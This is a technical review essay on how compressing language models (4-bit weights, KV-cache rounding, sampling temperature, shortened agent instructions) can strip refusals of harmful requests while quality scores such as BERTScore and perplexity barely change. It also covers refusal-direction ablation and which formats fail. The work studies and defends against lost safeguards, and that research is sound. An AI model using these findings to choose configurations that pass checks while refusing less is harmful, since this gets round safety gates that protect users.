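The GPTQ build of llama3.2-1b refused 56 of the 220 prompts, while the baseline refused 206. For phi-2, refusals fell from 129 to 7. Both builds would have passed a gate that required BERTScore to stay within 2 points.

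Some builds outside the class also lost many refusals. The AWQ and GPTQ versions of qwen2.5-1.5b lost 24.5 and 47.7 points, but their BERTScore fell by about 13 points, so a quality check would have stopped them.

### Why quality scores can rise as refusals fall

Kadadekar's data also appear in the technical reports of a project called Banterhearts, which give two explanations for the rising scores. *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026) says quality improves because the model complies with harmful prompts, writing long, coherent answers where it used to give short refusals. This can't explain the BERTScore results in the table, because Kadadekar measured quality on separate, ordinary tasks.

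Banterhearts' *Technical Report 125 v3* (2026) gives the better explanation, that the gains are artefacts of a change in writing style. A score based on overlap rewards any change that brings an answer closer to the wording of the reference. Let *L* be the length of the longest shared word sequence, *a* the length of the answer and *r* the length of the reference. ROUGE-L is then

$$F=\frac{2PR}{P+R},\qquad P=\frac{L}{a},\quad R=\frac{L}{r}$$

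Suppose the reference has 40 words, and a model's 200-word answer contains all of them in order. Then *P* is 0.2, *R* is 1 and the score is 0.33. If the model cuts 100 words of padding, the score rises to 0.57 although the answer contains the same information.

The GPTQ build of llama3.2-1b gained 27 points of ROUGE-L. Its answers were only 14 percent shorter on average, so length alone probably doesn't account for the gain. The answers also became more repetitive, with the share of distinct four-word sequences falling from 99.6 to 84.8 percent, which doesn't suggest that the writing improved.

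On ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the 16-bit phi-2 baseline scored 8 percent and the GPTQ build 71 percent. Guessing among four options would score about 25 percent, so 8 percent suggests that the scoring software couldn't read many of the baseline's answers. Compression apparently changed the format of the answers rather than adding knowledge. A developer who required 50 percent on MMLU would have rejected the 16-bit model and accepted the GPTQ build.

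Like perplexity on Wikipedia text, a quality score does not measure whether a model still refuses harmful requests if none of its tasks contains one. Whether a model refuses depends largely on the first few tokens of its reply, and compression can change those tokens without making the model's summaries any worse.

### A change of software

The audit's most serious weakness is that the software changed along with the quantization. The AWQ and GPTQ builds ran in Hugging Face's Transformers library, while the baselines ran in Ollama, which is built on llama.cpp. Banterhearts admits that the study can't separate the effect of the format from that of the software. Kadadekar's own list of limitations omits this problem.

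The difference could matter a great deal, because a chat model is trained on requests with markers that show where the user's turn ends and its own begins. If only one program adds these markers, then in the other program the model may continue the text instead of answering as an assistant. It would then refuse less often and write in a different style, even with its weights unchanged. Nobody has shown that this happened here, but large gains in quality from a method that discards information are a reason to suspect it.

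Running the 16-bit models in Transformers on the same prompts would settle the matter. Kadadekar had already loaded them there for other measurements, so this control would take little extra work.

Other groups found smaller losses with AWQ. On 1,067 difficult prompts, Kharinaev and colleagues found that AWQ reduced Mistral-7B's share of safe answers by only 1.7 points, while Kadadekar's AWQ build of a Mistral 7B model lost 15.9 points of refusals. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared each build with an original running in the same software. One of the models was Llama-3.2-3B, which lost 22.7 points of refusals under AWQ in Kadadekar's audit. Kaya's default 4-bit build of it refused more often than the original, complying with 34.8 percent of 400 jailbreak prompts instead of 45.0 percent. It also refused more harmless requests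 worded like jailbreaks. An AWQ build of the same model didn't reproduce the shift. The prompts and settings differed, so this doesn't refute Kadadekar's figure, but it casts doubt on whether AWQ usually does so much damage.

The software problem also obscures a possible Goodhart effect. Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds are hidden-danger, compared with 2 of the 34 compressed llama.cpp builds. Kadadekar calibrated AWQ and GPTQ on 128 samples of WikiText-2 but used no calibration text for the llama.cpp formats. A difference between calibrated and plainly rounded builds would fit the causal variant of Goodhart's law. But every calibrated build ran in different software from its baseline, so the audit can't show whether the calibration or the software was responsible.

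### How the audit counted refusals

The refusal rates in the table come from a program that searches answers for about 15 patterns typical of refusals, so it misses refusals in unusual words. For the 8-bit version of Mistral, it detected refusals to 23.6 percent of the harmful prompts. Google's Gemma 3 12B, a language model used as a judge, classified 91.3 percent of the answers as refusals. A change of 12 or 16 points in Mistral's pattern-based rate could therefore come mostly from changes in how it words its refusals.

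By the judge's count, the losses on the smaller models were substantial but milder. The GPTQ build of phi-2 refused 41.9 percent of the harmful prompts, compared with 70.0 percent for the 16-bit model, a fall of 28 points instead of 55. For llama3.2-1b with GPTQ, the fall was 44 points instead of 68.

But in at least one case, the judge's count showed a larger loss than the pattern count. The largest change the judge measured for any AWQ build was 56.8 points. That build must be one of the 7B models, because every smaller AWQ build refused at least 62 percent of the prompts by the judge's count. By pattern count, the two 7B models lost only about 15 points each under AWQ. The measured loss thus depends heavily on the counting method, though both methods show that some AWQ and GPTQ builds lost far more than 10 points.

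The results for four of the nine hidden-danger builds are less certain for another reason. Banterhearts gives 18.3 points as the smallest change in safety that its tests can reliably detect, and these four lost between 12 and 16 points. The other five, all AWQ or GPTQ builds of llama3.2-1b, llama3.2-3b and phi-2, lost more than 18.3 points, some of them much more.

Kadadekar also had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 relabel 11,470 answers. It agreed with Gemma on 89.9 percent of them, and no hidden-danger build changed class. One judge's errors are therefore unlikely to explain the result, but both judges are language models and could make the same errors. Kaya checked a different judge against human labels and found agreement on only 78 to 90 percent of replies, depending on the model. On Qwen2.5-3B, that judge labeled 21.1 percent of the replies harmful, while humans labeled 38.3 percent harmful.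 The length limit had cut off many of those replies after the model began to comply. Kharinaev and colleagues found 92 percent agreement between their judge and human experts.

### What the sign changes show

For each model, Kadadekar calculated the correlation within 36 pairs of quality and safety measures. Every pair correlated positively in some models and negatively in others. Kadadekar presents this as evidence that no quality measure can serve as a proxy for safety across models.

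The result is much less striking than it sounds. If quality and safety were unrelated, each model's correlation would be positive or negative with equal probability, like a coin toss. With six models, the probability of getting at least one of each sign is

$$1-2\left(\tfrac12\right)^6=\tfrac{31}{32}\approx 0.97$$

Chance alone would therefore split about 35 of the 36 pairings on average. If the pairings were independent, all 36 would split nearly a third of the time, and their heavy overlap makes that outcome even more likely. The sign changes therefore can't show that quality and safety really move together in some model families and in opposite directions in others.

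These results count against a strong relationship that holds everywhere. If nine models in ten had a positive correlation, a pairing would split between positive and negative correlations only 47 percent of the time, so it would be surprising for all 36 pairings to split. The evidence fits a weak relationship or none, and either is a problem for a metric used as a gate.

Each model's correlation between BERTScore and refusal rate is based on five to eight builds. The correlations range from −0.69 for phi-2 to +0.94 for qwen2.5-1.5b. Only the qwen2.5-1.5b result is statistically significant, and in that model quality and refusals fell together, which is the pattern a quality gate depends on. Kadadekar accepts that the individual correlations have little statistical power and calls the hidden-danger builds the decisive evidence.

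### The refusal direction survives

Quality scores might fail because they look only at output. The audit therefore also looked for signs of lost refusals inside the models. Earlier work by Andy Arditi and colleagues had found that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls whether it refuses. The usual way to find it is to subtract the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones:

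$$d=\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}},\qquad \cos\theta=\frac{d_{\text{ref}}\cdot d_{\text{build}}}{\|d_{\text{ref}}\|\,\|d_{\text{build}}\|}$$

A cosine of 1 means the direction is the same in the build as in the reference model. The cosine stayed above 0.97 (an angle of at most about 14 degrees) in every AWQ and GPTQ build, including those that had lost most of their refusals. According to Kaya, Chhabra and Khalili had reported in 2025 values above 0.99 for 8-bit and AWQ builds.

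One possible reason for the miss is that cosine similarity ignores magnitude. Suppose a harmful prompt moves the build's activations only half as far along the refusal direction as it moves the reference model's. The cosine is still 1, but the signal may be too weak to trigger a refusal. Kadadekar proposes measuring this magnitude in future work.

Measuring movement along the refusal direction may not be enough either. Kaya found that 4-bit rounding error pushed activations along it in the two models whose behaviour changed, but builds whose behaviour stayed the same showed the same kind of movement.

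Two of Kadadekar's remaining internal measures, the model's uncertainty about its first token and its general confidence, also failed to separate dangerous builds from harmless ones. Neurons that respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much quantization error as other neurons. This was true across the AWQ and GPTQ builds, so it might help explain why quantization affects refusals, but it doesn't show which builds are dangerous. With only 11 such builds, the comparisons could also have missed all but a strong relationship. Kadadekar's screen based on the wording of refusals worked better, but it still requires running the build on harmful prompts.

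### Which bit-widths preserve refusals

The audit is reassuring for many users of llama.cpp formats, because none of the 16 compressed builds at 8, 6 or 5 bits was hidden-danger. The table gives approximate bits per weight and the largest change in refusals that the judge found for any model.

| Format | Bits per weight | Builds | Hidden-danger builds | Largest judged change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
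| Q8_0 | 8.0 | 4 | 0 | 2.60 |
| Q6_K | 6.5 | 6 | 0 | 1.82 |
| Q5_K_M | 5.5 | 6 | 0 | 2.73 |
| Q4_K_M | 4.85 | 6 | 0 | 2.73 |
| Q3_K_S | 3.5 | 6 | 1 | 8.18 |
| Q2_K | 2.5 | 6 | 1 | 16.36 |
| AWQ | about 4.0 | 5 | 3 | 56.82 |
| GPTQ | about 4.0 | 6 | 4 | 51.36 |

In the Q5_K_M format, the pattern count changed by between −1.8 and +3.2 points, or at most seven prompts out of 220. A developer who used one of these formats and checked only quality would have made no serious mistake about refusals on these six models. Still, 16 builds of six small models can't rule out occasional failures. Even if the builds were a random sample, finding no failures among them would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 17 percent.

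The count of zero for Q4_K_M depends on a borderline case. By pattern count, the Q4_K_M build of llama3.2-3b refused 146 of the 220 prompts, and its baseline refused 168. That is a loss of exactly 10 points, and its BERTScore fell by only 0.89, so it meets the definition of hidden-danger as written. Kadadekar doesn't list it. The judge found a change of at most 2.73 points for any build in this format, so the omission is probably harmless, but it shows that builds near the cutoff can differ very little and still fall into different classes.

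#### Equal size, different effect

Kaya's results help explain why the number of bits is an unreliable guide. The Q4_K_M format did not significantly change the behaviour of either Qwen2.5-3B or Llama-3.2-3B. But a different format, which also uses 5.0 bits per weight by Kaya's accounting, made Qwen2.5-3B more likely to continue a harmful reply when given the reply's first eight tokens. With the default 4-bit format, the share of replies that the judge found to continue into harmful content rose from 18.0 to 24.2 percent.

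To find out whether the amount of error or its pattern was responsible, Kaya took the difference *D* between the 4-bit weights and the original weights *W*, and built further versions of the form

$$W_t=W+tD$$

Setting *t* to 1 gives the ordinary 4-bit build, and setting it to −1 gives a build with an error of the same size in the opposite direction. Behaviour changed almost in proportion to *t*, and shifted the opposite way when *t* was −1. Random errors of the same size shifted behaviour by up to several points in either direction, but these shifts averaged close to zero.

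A developer therefore can't tell from how much the weights or predictions changed whether a build will refuse more or less. With half the ordinary error, Llama-3.2-3B predicted text almost as well as before, but its compliance with the jailbreak prompts had already fallen by 5.8 points. MXFP4 damaged Qwen2.5-3B's predictions more than any other format did, yet had no detectable effect on how often the model continued harmful replies. That build's perplexity ratio was about 1.30 on the original model's own harmless answers. A gate with a limit of 1.15 would reject it but pass a Llama build with a ratio of 1.04, even though the Llama build's refusals had risen by 10 points.

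### Other models and methods

The safety ranking of quantization methods also depends on the model. Kharinaev and colleagues had a judge rate two models' answers to their 1,067 difficult prompts. The table gives the percentage rated safe.

| Build | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 93.1 | 84.8 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 89.5 | 83.1 |
| QUIK, 4-bit | 93.3 | 76.4 |
| QuIP#, 4-bit | 84.4 | 79.5 |
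| AQLM, 2-bit | 89.0 | 77.9 |
| QuIP#, 2-bit | 84.3 | 70.1 |

QUIK, which leaves some of the most sensitive weights unquantized, was the safest 4-bit method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. Human experts confirmed the Llama result, rating 90.75 percent of the QUIK build's answers safe, compared with 90.59 percent for the original Llama. On Llama, a 2-bit build made with AQLM also gave more safe answers than a 4-bit build made with QuIP#. Kaya reports that an expanded version of the audit, covering 66 quantized variants, again found no method that was consistently the safest.

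The same audit shows that a model can keep its knowledge about safety while behaving less safely, a change that tests of knowledge alone can miss. Kharinaev and colleagues included a version of Llama with its refusal direction deliberately removed. It scored 73.9 percent on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of knowledge about safety, the same as the original. But when the experts read its answers to real requests, the share they rated safe fell from 90.6 to 58.7 percent.

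Results are similarly mixed for pruning and distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) compared 17 combinations of model and compression method and found a rank correlation of −0.04 between retained performance and retained safety. With 17 cases, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.45, so a moderate relationship remains possible. Performance correlated much more strongly with truthfulness, robustness and ethical judgment (0.73 to 0.90).

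In their results for Llama-3.1-8B, capability scores mispredict safety in both directions. GPTQ kept 99.9 percent of the model's score on knowledge benchmarks but only 84.4 percent of its safety score, while AWQ kept 98.0 percent of the safety score. Removing half the weights with Wanda left only 40 percent of the reasoning score but 100.7 percent of the safety score. On Qwen-2.5-7B, however, Wanda cut the safety score to 76.7 percent of the original.

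A compressed model that refuses less could still appear to have kept all of its safety. Von Rad and colleagues' safety score averages three parts: resistance to jailbreaks, refusal of misuse, and avoidance of needless refusals. If a model keeps 95 percent of the first and 90 percent of the second but improves the third to 118 percent, its safety score is 101 percent.

Compression can also change a model's social bias while barely changing its perplexity. In 2026, researchers gave 12,148 questions designed to reveal stereotypes to compressed versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini. At 4 bits, perplexity rose by less than 3 percent, but the compressed models gave stereotyped answers to 2.5 to 5.6 percent of the questions that the uncompressed models had answered without bias. At 3 bits, the share was 6 to 21 percent.

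These figures count only changes for the worse. As with the flips on ordinary benchmarks, some biased answers may have become unbiased, so the net effect may be smaller. Kaya's 8-bit builds, for example, changed the judged label on 3 to 10 percent of the harmful prompts but did not significantly change the overall rate of harmful replies. This objection is weaker for the 3-bit bias results, because the models also became 17.4 percent less willing to choose the answer "unknown", which is often the unbiased one.

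#### Is this Goodhart's law?

Von Rad and colleagues think that compressed models keep knowledge but lose reasoning partly because of how the field selects compression methods. Developers usually validate these methods on knowledge benchmarks such as MMLU, and the field has kept the ones that do well there, without selecting for reasoning. The best evidence for this comes from an experiment in which von Rad's team replaced the web text used to calibrate pruning with reasoning problems. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose from 36.9 to 55 percent for a pruned Llama-3.1-8B. What a method preserves therefore depends partly on what its developer optimises, though the same change did not significantly improve quantized models.

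Their work includes no comparable experiment for refusals. One would require calibrating otherwise identical builds with and without harmful requests and refusals in the calibration text, then running them in the same software. If the added text restored the refusals without changing the quality score, that would support the causal explanation for calibrated builds.

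## Cache precision and sampling temperature

An acceptance gate usually tests a set of weights, but the operator who runs the model then makes choices that change its behaviour without changing the weights. Two of these are how precisely the server stores the KV cache, which holds intermediate results the model reuses as it generates text, and how randomly it samples each token. Ferrara (2026), in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, complains that compressed models inherit the safety evaluation of the full-precision original and that hardly anyone rechecks them. Similarly, a build that has already passed may keep its result without a recheck when an operator turns on cache compression.

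### How rounding the cache changes a reply

Each layer of a model computes a key vector and a value vector for every token in its context. To work out the next token, the layer compares a query *Q* with all the stored keys *K* and mixes the values *V* accordingly:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}\Big)V$$

where *d* is the length of the vectors. The keys determine how much attention each earlier token gets, and the values determine what it contributes. The cache grows with every token. For Llama 3.1 8B with a context of 128,000 tokens it takes up about 17 GB at 16 bits, according to *Runtime-Certified Bounded-Error Quantized Attention* (2026), which is slightly more than the weights. Storing it at 8 bits halves that.

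The rounding resembles weight quantization, but the server does it continually, on numbers that depend on the prompt. In a common scheme, the software takes the smallest and largest entries of a token's vector and divides the range between them into equal steps of size

$$s=\frac{x_{\max}-x_{\min}}{2^b-1}$$

where *b* is the number of bits. Suppose one channel (a fixed position in the vector) has the value 29.5 and all the others lie between −0.5 and 0.5. At 4 bits the step is 2, so all the small entries become 0 and whatever they encoded is gone. At 8 bits the step is 0.12, and they keep about nine distinct values. Keys often have such outlier channels. In one layer of Qwen-2.5-14B, *MixKVQ* (2025) found much larger rounding errors in certain key channels, while the errors in the values were fairly even.

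*KVarN* (2026) describes how the error from rounding keys and values can build up from layer to layer. Attention over the rounded keys and values gives a slightly wrong output, and the next layer computes its own keys and values from that output. These are already wrong before the server rounds them too. Eventually the error may change which token the model picks, and from then on the model is continuing a different text.

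A longer context doesn't necessarily make this worse. *Mix-Quant* (2026) argues that errors in text the model only reads stay limited, because the tokens are fixed and most of them get very little attention. Errors made while the model writes can accumulate, especially in long agent runs, and a perplexity test doesn't measure this accumulation.

The effect of cache precision also depends on the weights. *Why Gated DeltaNet Survives 4-Bit Quantization* (2026) stored the cache of a 27-billion-parameter model in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format. Task scores stayed within their normal variation, but perplexity at 32,000 tokens rose by 0.13. In a build with 4-bit weights and activations, the same cache setting raised perplexity by 0.41.

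### Refusals with a compressed cache

In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) kept the weights of eleven chat models at 16 bits and rounded only the cache. The models had 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, and the five test sets contained 1,894 prompts in total. The WildGuard classifier labelled the replies as refusals or compliance, and agreed with human labels on 94 percent of a sample of 200. The paper's best-known result is that Mistral-7B with a 4-bit cache lost 15.2 percent of its refusals at a perplexity ratio of only 1.03.

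The table gives refusal rates on the 520 harmful requests of AdvBench, in percent, and perplexity ratios calculated from the paper's WikiText-103 results.

| Model | 16-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit | 2-bit | Perplexity ratio, 4-bit | Perplexity ratio, 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.0 | 10.0 | 19.4 | 20.2 | 6,900 | 10,700 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 93.8 | 91.9 | 47.7 | 14.4 | 1.09 | 9.06 |
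| Phi-3.5-mini | 96.9 | 93.5 | 55.8 | 1.9 | 1.19 | 4.95 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 91.9 | 88.5 | 74.6 | 16.9 | 1.03 | 1.26 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.1 | 61.9 | 63.5 | 17.7 | 1.03 | 1.35 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 72.7 | 72.7 | 77.5 | 6.5 | 1.10 | 2.58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.1 | 94.4 | 96.3 | 40.6 | 1.12 | 4.81 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99.0 | 98.8 | 98.3 | 8.1 | 1.02 | 1.52 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 98.1 | 98.5 | 97.3 | 49.2 | 1.02 | 1.20 |
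| Yi-1.5-34B | 94.8 | 93.8 | 94.4 | 12.9 | 1.03 | 2.40 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 98.8 | 99.0 | 98.1 | 1.5 | 1.10 | 3.63 |

As cache precision is reduced, Qwen-2.5-7B is the first model whose refusal rate clearly drops. On a smaller set of 19 harmful requests, it lost 28 percent of its refusals at 6 bits and 83 percent at 5. The drop comes at 3 bits for DeepSeek-7B, Phi-3.5-mini and Yi-1.5-9B, and only at 2 for the other models. A model's family doesn't reliably predict when the drop will come, since Qwen-2.5-72B keeps its refusals down to 3 bits.

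Xu and colleagues count only refusals that turn into compliance, so they place Mistral-7B's failure at 4 bits. Mistral refused 328 requests with the 16-bit cache. With the 4-bit cache, it complied with 50 of those but refused about 44 requests that it had previously answered. Total refusals fell by six, which could easily be due to chance. In Nikolić and colleagues' terms, the volume of flips was large, but they were split almost evenly between the two directions.

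Small disturbances often have this effect. Kaya attributes the flips in 8-bit builds to replies close to the boundary between refusing and complying, where a different early token can change the outcome in either direction. On ordinary benchmarks, *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) found that running the same model on another type of GPU flipped 2.7 percent of answers, 327 in one direction and 363 in the other. Mistral's 50 lost refusals don't show that it became more compliant overall, but they would still matter to a company that had approved the model based on a list of specific requests.

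The paper's claim that perplexity can't detect the collapse also looks too strong. A tester who applied the limit of 1.15 with the compressed cache switched on would reject every configuration in the table whose refusal rate fell by more than 3.4 points. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, the largest loss among the accepted configurations would be 2.2 points. The tester would also reject some harmless configurations, such as Llama with a 3-bit cache. Perplexity still ranks the configurations badly, since Yi-1.5-9B lost 17 points at a ratio of 1.26 while Llama lost none at 4.81. A tester who relaxed the limit to 1.3 would accept that Yi configuration.

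None of this helps if the tester measures perplexity with a 16-bit cache and the operator later switches to a 4-bit cache. Qwen-2.5-7B would pass with a perplexity ratio of 1.00 and then comply with nine in ten of the harmful requests.

#### Following instructions at 8 bits

A less prominent result matters more for agents. With an 8-bit cache, Qwen-2.5-7B kept nearly all its refusals and had a perplexity ratio of 1.06, but the share of IFEval prompts on which it followed every checkable instruction fell from 69.5 to 59.9 percent. The model would pass both a perplexity limit and a refusal test in this configuration, despite following instructions less reliably. Part of the drop may be noise, because a repeat of the 16-bit run in a separate session scored only 64.0 percent.

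#### Results in serving software

Xu and colleagues simulated the rounding in most of their experiments, but they also ran Qwen-2.5-7B on 100 AdvBench requests in vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. The model refused 99 requests with a 16-bit cache, 93 with the FP8 format e4m3, and 69 with e5m2. Both FP8 formats use 8 bits per number but divide them differently, so rounding can change a number by up to about 6 percent in e4m3 and 11 percent in e5m2. Because the model started with 99 refusals, almost all the flips had to be from refusal to compliance, so the 30-point drop under e5m2 is a real fall in the refusal rate. Qwen-2.5-7B was the most fragile model in the study and the only one they tested in vLLM.

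*Fast 4-bit KV-Cache Decoding on Hopper GPUs Without FP4 Hardware* (2026) found a similar weakness in reasoning models of the Qwen2 family. With vLLM's FP8 cache, one model's perplexity rose from 6.27 to 231, and it solved 1.6 percent of a set of mathematics problems. A perplexity test in the deployed configuration would have caught this.

### Why some models fail earlier

Xu and colleagues attribute the differences to where a model encodes refusal. If the relevant channels have small values, an outlier elsewhere in the vector makes the rounding steps too coarse for them, as in the example with the value 29.5. Giving small groups of channels their own scale should restore the refusals. For Gemma-2-9B at 2 bits, using one scale per 64 channels cut the share of lost refusals from 92.0 to 2.7 percent. If the refusal channels are themselves outliers, finer scales should help less. For Qwen-2.5-7B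 at 4 bits, groups of 64 hardly helped, but keeping the cache of the first two layers at 16 bits cut the share of lost refusals from 90.3 to 1.9 percent.

The size of the error was again a poor predictor of the loss. KIVI, a quantizer that gives each key channel its own scale, reduced Qwen's loss at 4 bits to 13.8 percent, although its mean squared error was higher than the simple scheme's (0.78 against 0.59).

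The mathematical part of the explanation is weaker. Let α be the average energy (squared activation) per dimension in the directions that carry refusal, divided by the average over all dimensions. If rounding noise is equally strong in every direction, then

$$\frac{\mathrm{SNR}_{\text{all}}}{\mathrm{SNR}_{\text{refusal}}}=\frac{1}{\alpha}$$

where SNR is the ratio of signal to noise. The paper says that refusal is 100 to 1,000 times as vulnerable as the representation as a whole, which requires an α between 0.01 and 0.001. Xu and colleagues chose this range because it would fit their results, and they didn't measure it.

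They also model refusal as a margin *m* that noise with standard deviation σ can overcome, so that a refusal flips with probability Φ(−*m*/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A margin of 3σ at 4 bits gives a flip rate of 0.1 percent. Each lost bit slightly more than doubles the rounding step, and σ with it, so the rate rises to 8 percent at 3 bits and 27 percent at 2. This explains sudden failures, but noise that averages zero cannot flip more than half the refusals, and at 2 bits most of the models lost over 80 percent of theirs. Either the errors are biased toward compliance or the model has stopped working normally. The second explanation is more likely for Qwen-2.5-7B at 4 bits, because its perplexity was about 45,000 and it refused 97 percent of a set of harmless prompts.

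Prepending 512 to 8,192 tokens of encyclopedia text didn't systematically increase the losses in the two models Xu and colleagues tested. That fits *Mix-Quant*'s argument, because the models only read the added text and wrote at most 256 tokens. An agent that writes thousands of tokens could behave differently.

### Sampling temperature

A model gives each candidate token *i* a score *zᵢ*, and the temperature *T* determines how these scores become probabilities:

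$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At a temperature of 0, the server always picks the highest-scoring token. Higher temperatures raise the chance of picking lower-scoring tokens. Suppose that at *T* = 1 a model opens its reply to a harmful request with a refusal 95 percent of the time and with compliance 5 percent of the time. At *T* = 0 it always opens with a refusal, and at *T* = 0.5 it opens with compliance 0.3 percent of the time. A user who tries twenty times has a 5 percent chance of getting at least one compliant opening at *T* = 0.5 and a 64 percent chance at *T* = 1.

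In *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, Prasad and Pal (2026) tested nine models at combinations of weight precision (16, 8 and 4 bits) and sampling temperature (six values from 0 to 1). Six language models judged about 322,000 replies. Reducing the weights to 4 bits lowered the attack success rate or left it unchanged for seven of the nine models. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, the weakest model to begin with, whose attack success rate rose from 18.5 to 36.0 percent.

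Higher temperatures mostly made decisions less stable. For vulnerable models, the rate at which decisions flipped reached 53.0 percent at a temperature of 1, even where the average success rate changed only modestly. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that the flip rate of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 5.1 percent at temperature 0 to 23.6 percent at 1. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a higher temperature always made Llama-based models more harmful on average but had no discernible effect on Mistral-based ones.

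The two settings don't systematically make each other worse. If 4-bit weights alone added 5 points to the attack success rate and a high temperature alone added 4, independent effects would add up to 9. Prasad and Pal's index of the difference between the joint effect and such a sum ranged from −0.195 to +0.045, so the joint effect was usually smaller than the sum. This is only partly reassuring, because if one setting has already removed most of a model's refusals, the other can't remove many more. The settings may also overlap in what they change. *TempQuant* (2026) describes a quantized model by its effective temperature, which is the temperature at which the 16-bit model would be equally uncertain on the same text. If this differs from the temperature the operator requested, quantization has already changed how randomly the model samples.

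Nobody seems to have run the same factorial experiment with cache precision. Xu and colleagues came closest by repeating four of their tests at a temperature of 0.6. The share of lost refusals changed by less than 5 percentage points in each model, and the largest change was a decrease.

### Accepting a configuration

These results mean a certificate should cover the weights together with the cache format, the serving software and the sampling settings. Giving only the cache's number of bits isn't specific enough. For Qwen-2.5-7B, simulated 8-bit integer rounding removed 0.2 percent of refusals and e5m2 removed 30.3 percent, though an operator could describe both as an 8-bit cache.

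Testing every combination would take a lot of compute, since four cache formats and six temperatures already make 24 configurations of a single build. A developer could instead test the settings most likely to cause trouble, drawing several samples per request if the temperature is above 0, and permit only those that pass. Hardware changes probably need only a lighter check, given how evenly their flips cancelled out. An average over test prompts still can't show whether compression is damaging the response to the current request. *WitCert* (2026) tries to address this by bounding the cache error while the model runs.

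Goodhart's law doesn't cover an operator who changes the cache precision after the perplexity test, because the score was correct for the configuration tested and nobody optimised it. The law doesn't cover sampling temperature either. Testers compute perplexity from the model's unscaled probabilities, without sampling, so the score is the same at every temperature. It therefore had no relationship with the risk from temperature that optimisation could break.

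The extremal variant of Goodhart's law applies when an operator lowers the cache precision until perplexity reaches the limit. This moves the model toward the region where models fail abruptly. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, reports two failure modes in weight quantization: one in which the model's computations stay intact but lose precision, and another in which they break down. Cache quantization may behave similarly.

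The causal variant could apply to designers of cache formats. *Fast 4-bit KV-Cache Decoding on Hopper GPUs Without FP4 Hardware* required its new 4-bit format to stay within 0.1 of the original perplexity and within a KL divergence of 0.02, and it acknowledges that refusals weren't tested. The causal variant doesn't fit the operator, who compresses the cache to save memory and usually makes the score worse. The adversarial variant requires someone with a reason to mislead the tester, and none of these experiments involved such a person.

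## Compressing the text an agent reads and reasons with

Developers can also shorten the text an agent works with, leaving its weights unchanged. They may shorten the instructions and tool descriptions it starts with, the history of its work so far, or the reasoning it writes before acting. This saves money, because operators pay for every token an agent reads or writes, and helps the text fit in the context window, the limited number of tokens a model can read at once. If the shortening removes a rule, a model that would otherwise have obeyed that rule may break it.

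Evaluations of shortened text usually measure the tokens saved, the text's similarity to the original, and the agent's accuracy on its tasks. Similarity is a particularly weak guide to whether a prohibition has survived. Suppose an agent's history has 2,000 tokens, including one 12-token order not to email anyone outside the company. Deleting the order removes 0.6 percent of the text and gives the same ROUGE-L score as deleting 12 tokens of small talk. With the full history as the reference, precision is 1 and recall is 1,988/2,000 = 0.994 in either case, so the F1 score is 0.997.

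Real summaries are much shorter, but their recall scores are no more informative. A summary made of 200 tokens copied in order from the 2,000-token history has a recall of 0.1 whether or not it includes the 12-token prohibition.

### Instructions and tool descriptions

An agent's standing instructions explain which tools it has, how to format a call, what it must not do and how to recover from an error. *Control Under Compression* (Hou and Yang, 2026) tested how far developers can shorten these instructions before the agent stops working. Hou and Yang wrote nine sets of instructions, averaging 1,451 tokens, for jobs such as scheduling across time zones, handling refunds and sorting incident reports. The tools stayed the same. Three Qwen models attempted 25 new tasks per set in a simulated environment, for a total of 15,525 runs. A program checked the final state and whether the agent had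 followed the rules, so a correct result reached through a forbidden action counted as a failure.

The simplest compression method, truncation, keeps the beginning and cuts the rest. Rewriting asks a language model for a shorter version, and section selection keeps whole sections in a fixed order of priority. LLMLingua, a published tool, uses a small language model to decide which individual tokens to delete. Hou and Yang's own method extracts the separate rules and looks for the most important set that fits:

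$$\max_{z}\sum_i w_i z_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad L(z)\le B$$

Here *zᵢ* is 1 if the method keeps rule *i* and 0 if it doesn't, *wᵢ* is the rule's risk weight, *L* is the length of the result and *B* is the token budget. The method can keep a rule only if it also keeps any others that rule depends on.

With the full instructions, the agents completed 93.8 percent of the tasks. The table gives the percentage completed with shortened instructions.

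| Method | 75% of text kept | 50% | 35% | 25% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section selection | 92.4 | 67.9 | 47.0 | 20.4 | 11.7 |
| Rewriting | 92.7 | 37.8 | 19.9 | 16.7 | 9.8 |
| Rule selection | 80.4 | 49.5 | 39.0 | 21.2 | 2.4 |
| Truncation | 55.4 | 22.1 | 16.6 | 16.1 | 0.3 |
| LLMLingua | not tested | 10.0 | not tested | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With the two best methods, cutting a quarter of the text did little harm and lowered the cost per run by 17 to 19 percent. With larger cuts, the number of tokens left is a poor predictor of how many tasks agents complete. At the 35 percent budget, section selection and rewriting both left about 503 tokens, but agents completed more than twice as many tasks with the selected sections as with the rewritten text.

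Of the 9,992 failed runs, 79.7 percent failed while executing a tool call, and 20.0 percent failed because the software couldn't parse the agent's output as an action. LLMLingua never preserved all the tool names and other identifiers an agent needed. Every run at its 25 percent budget ended in unreadable output.

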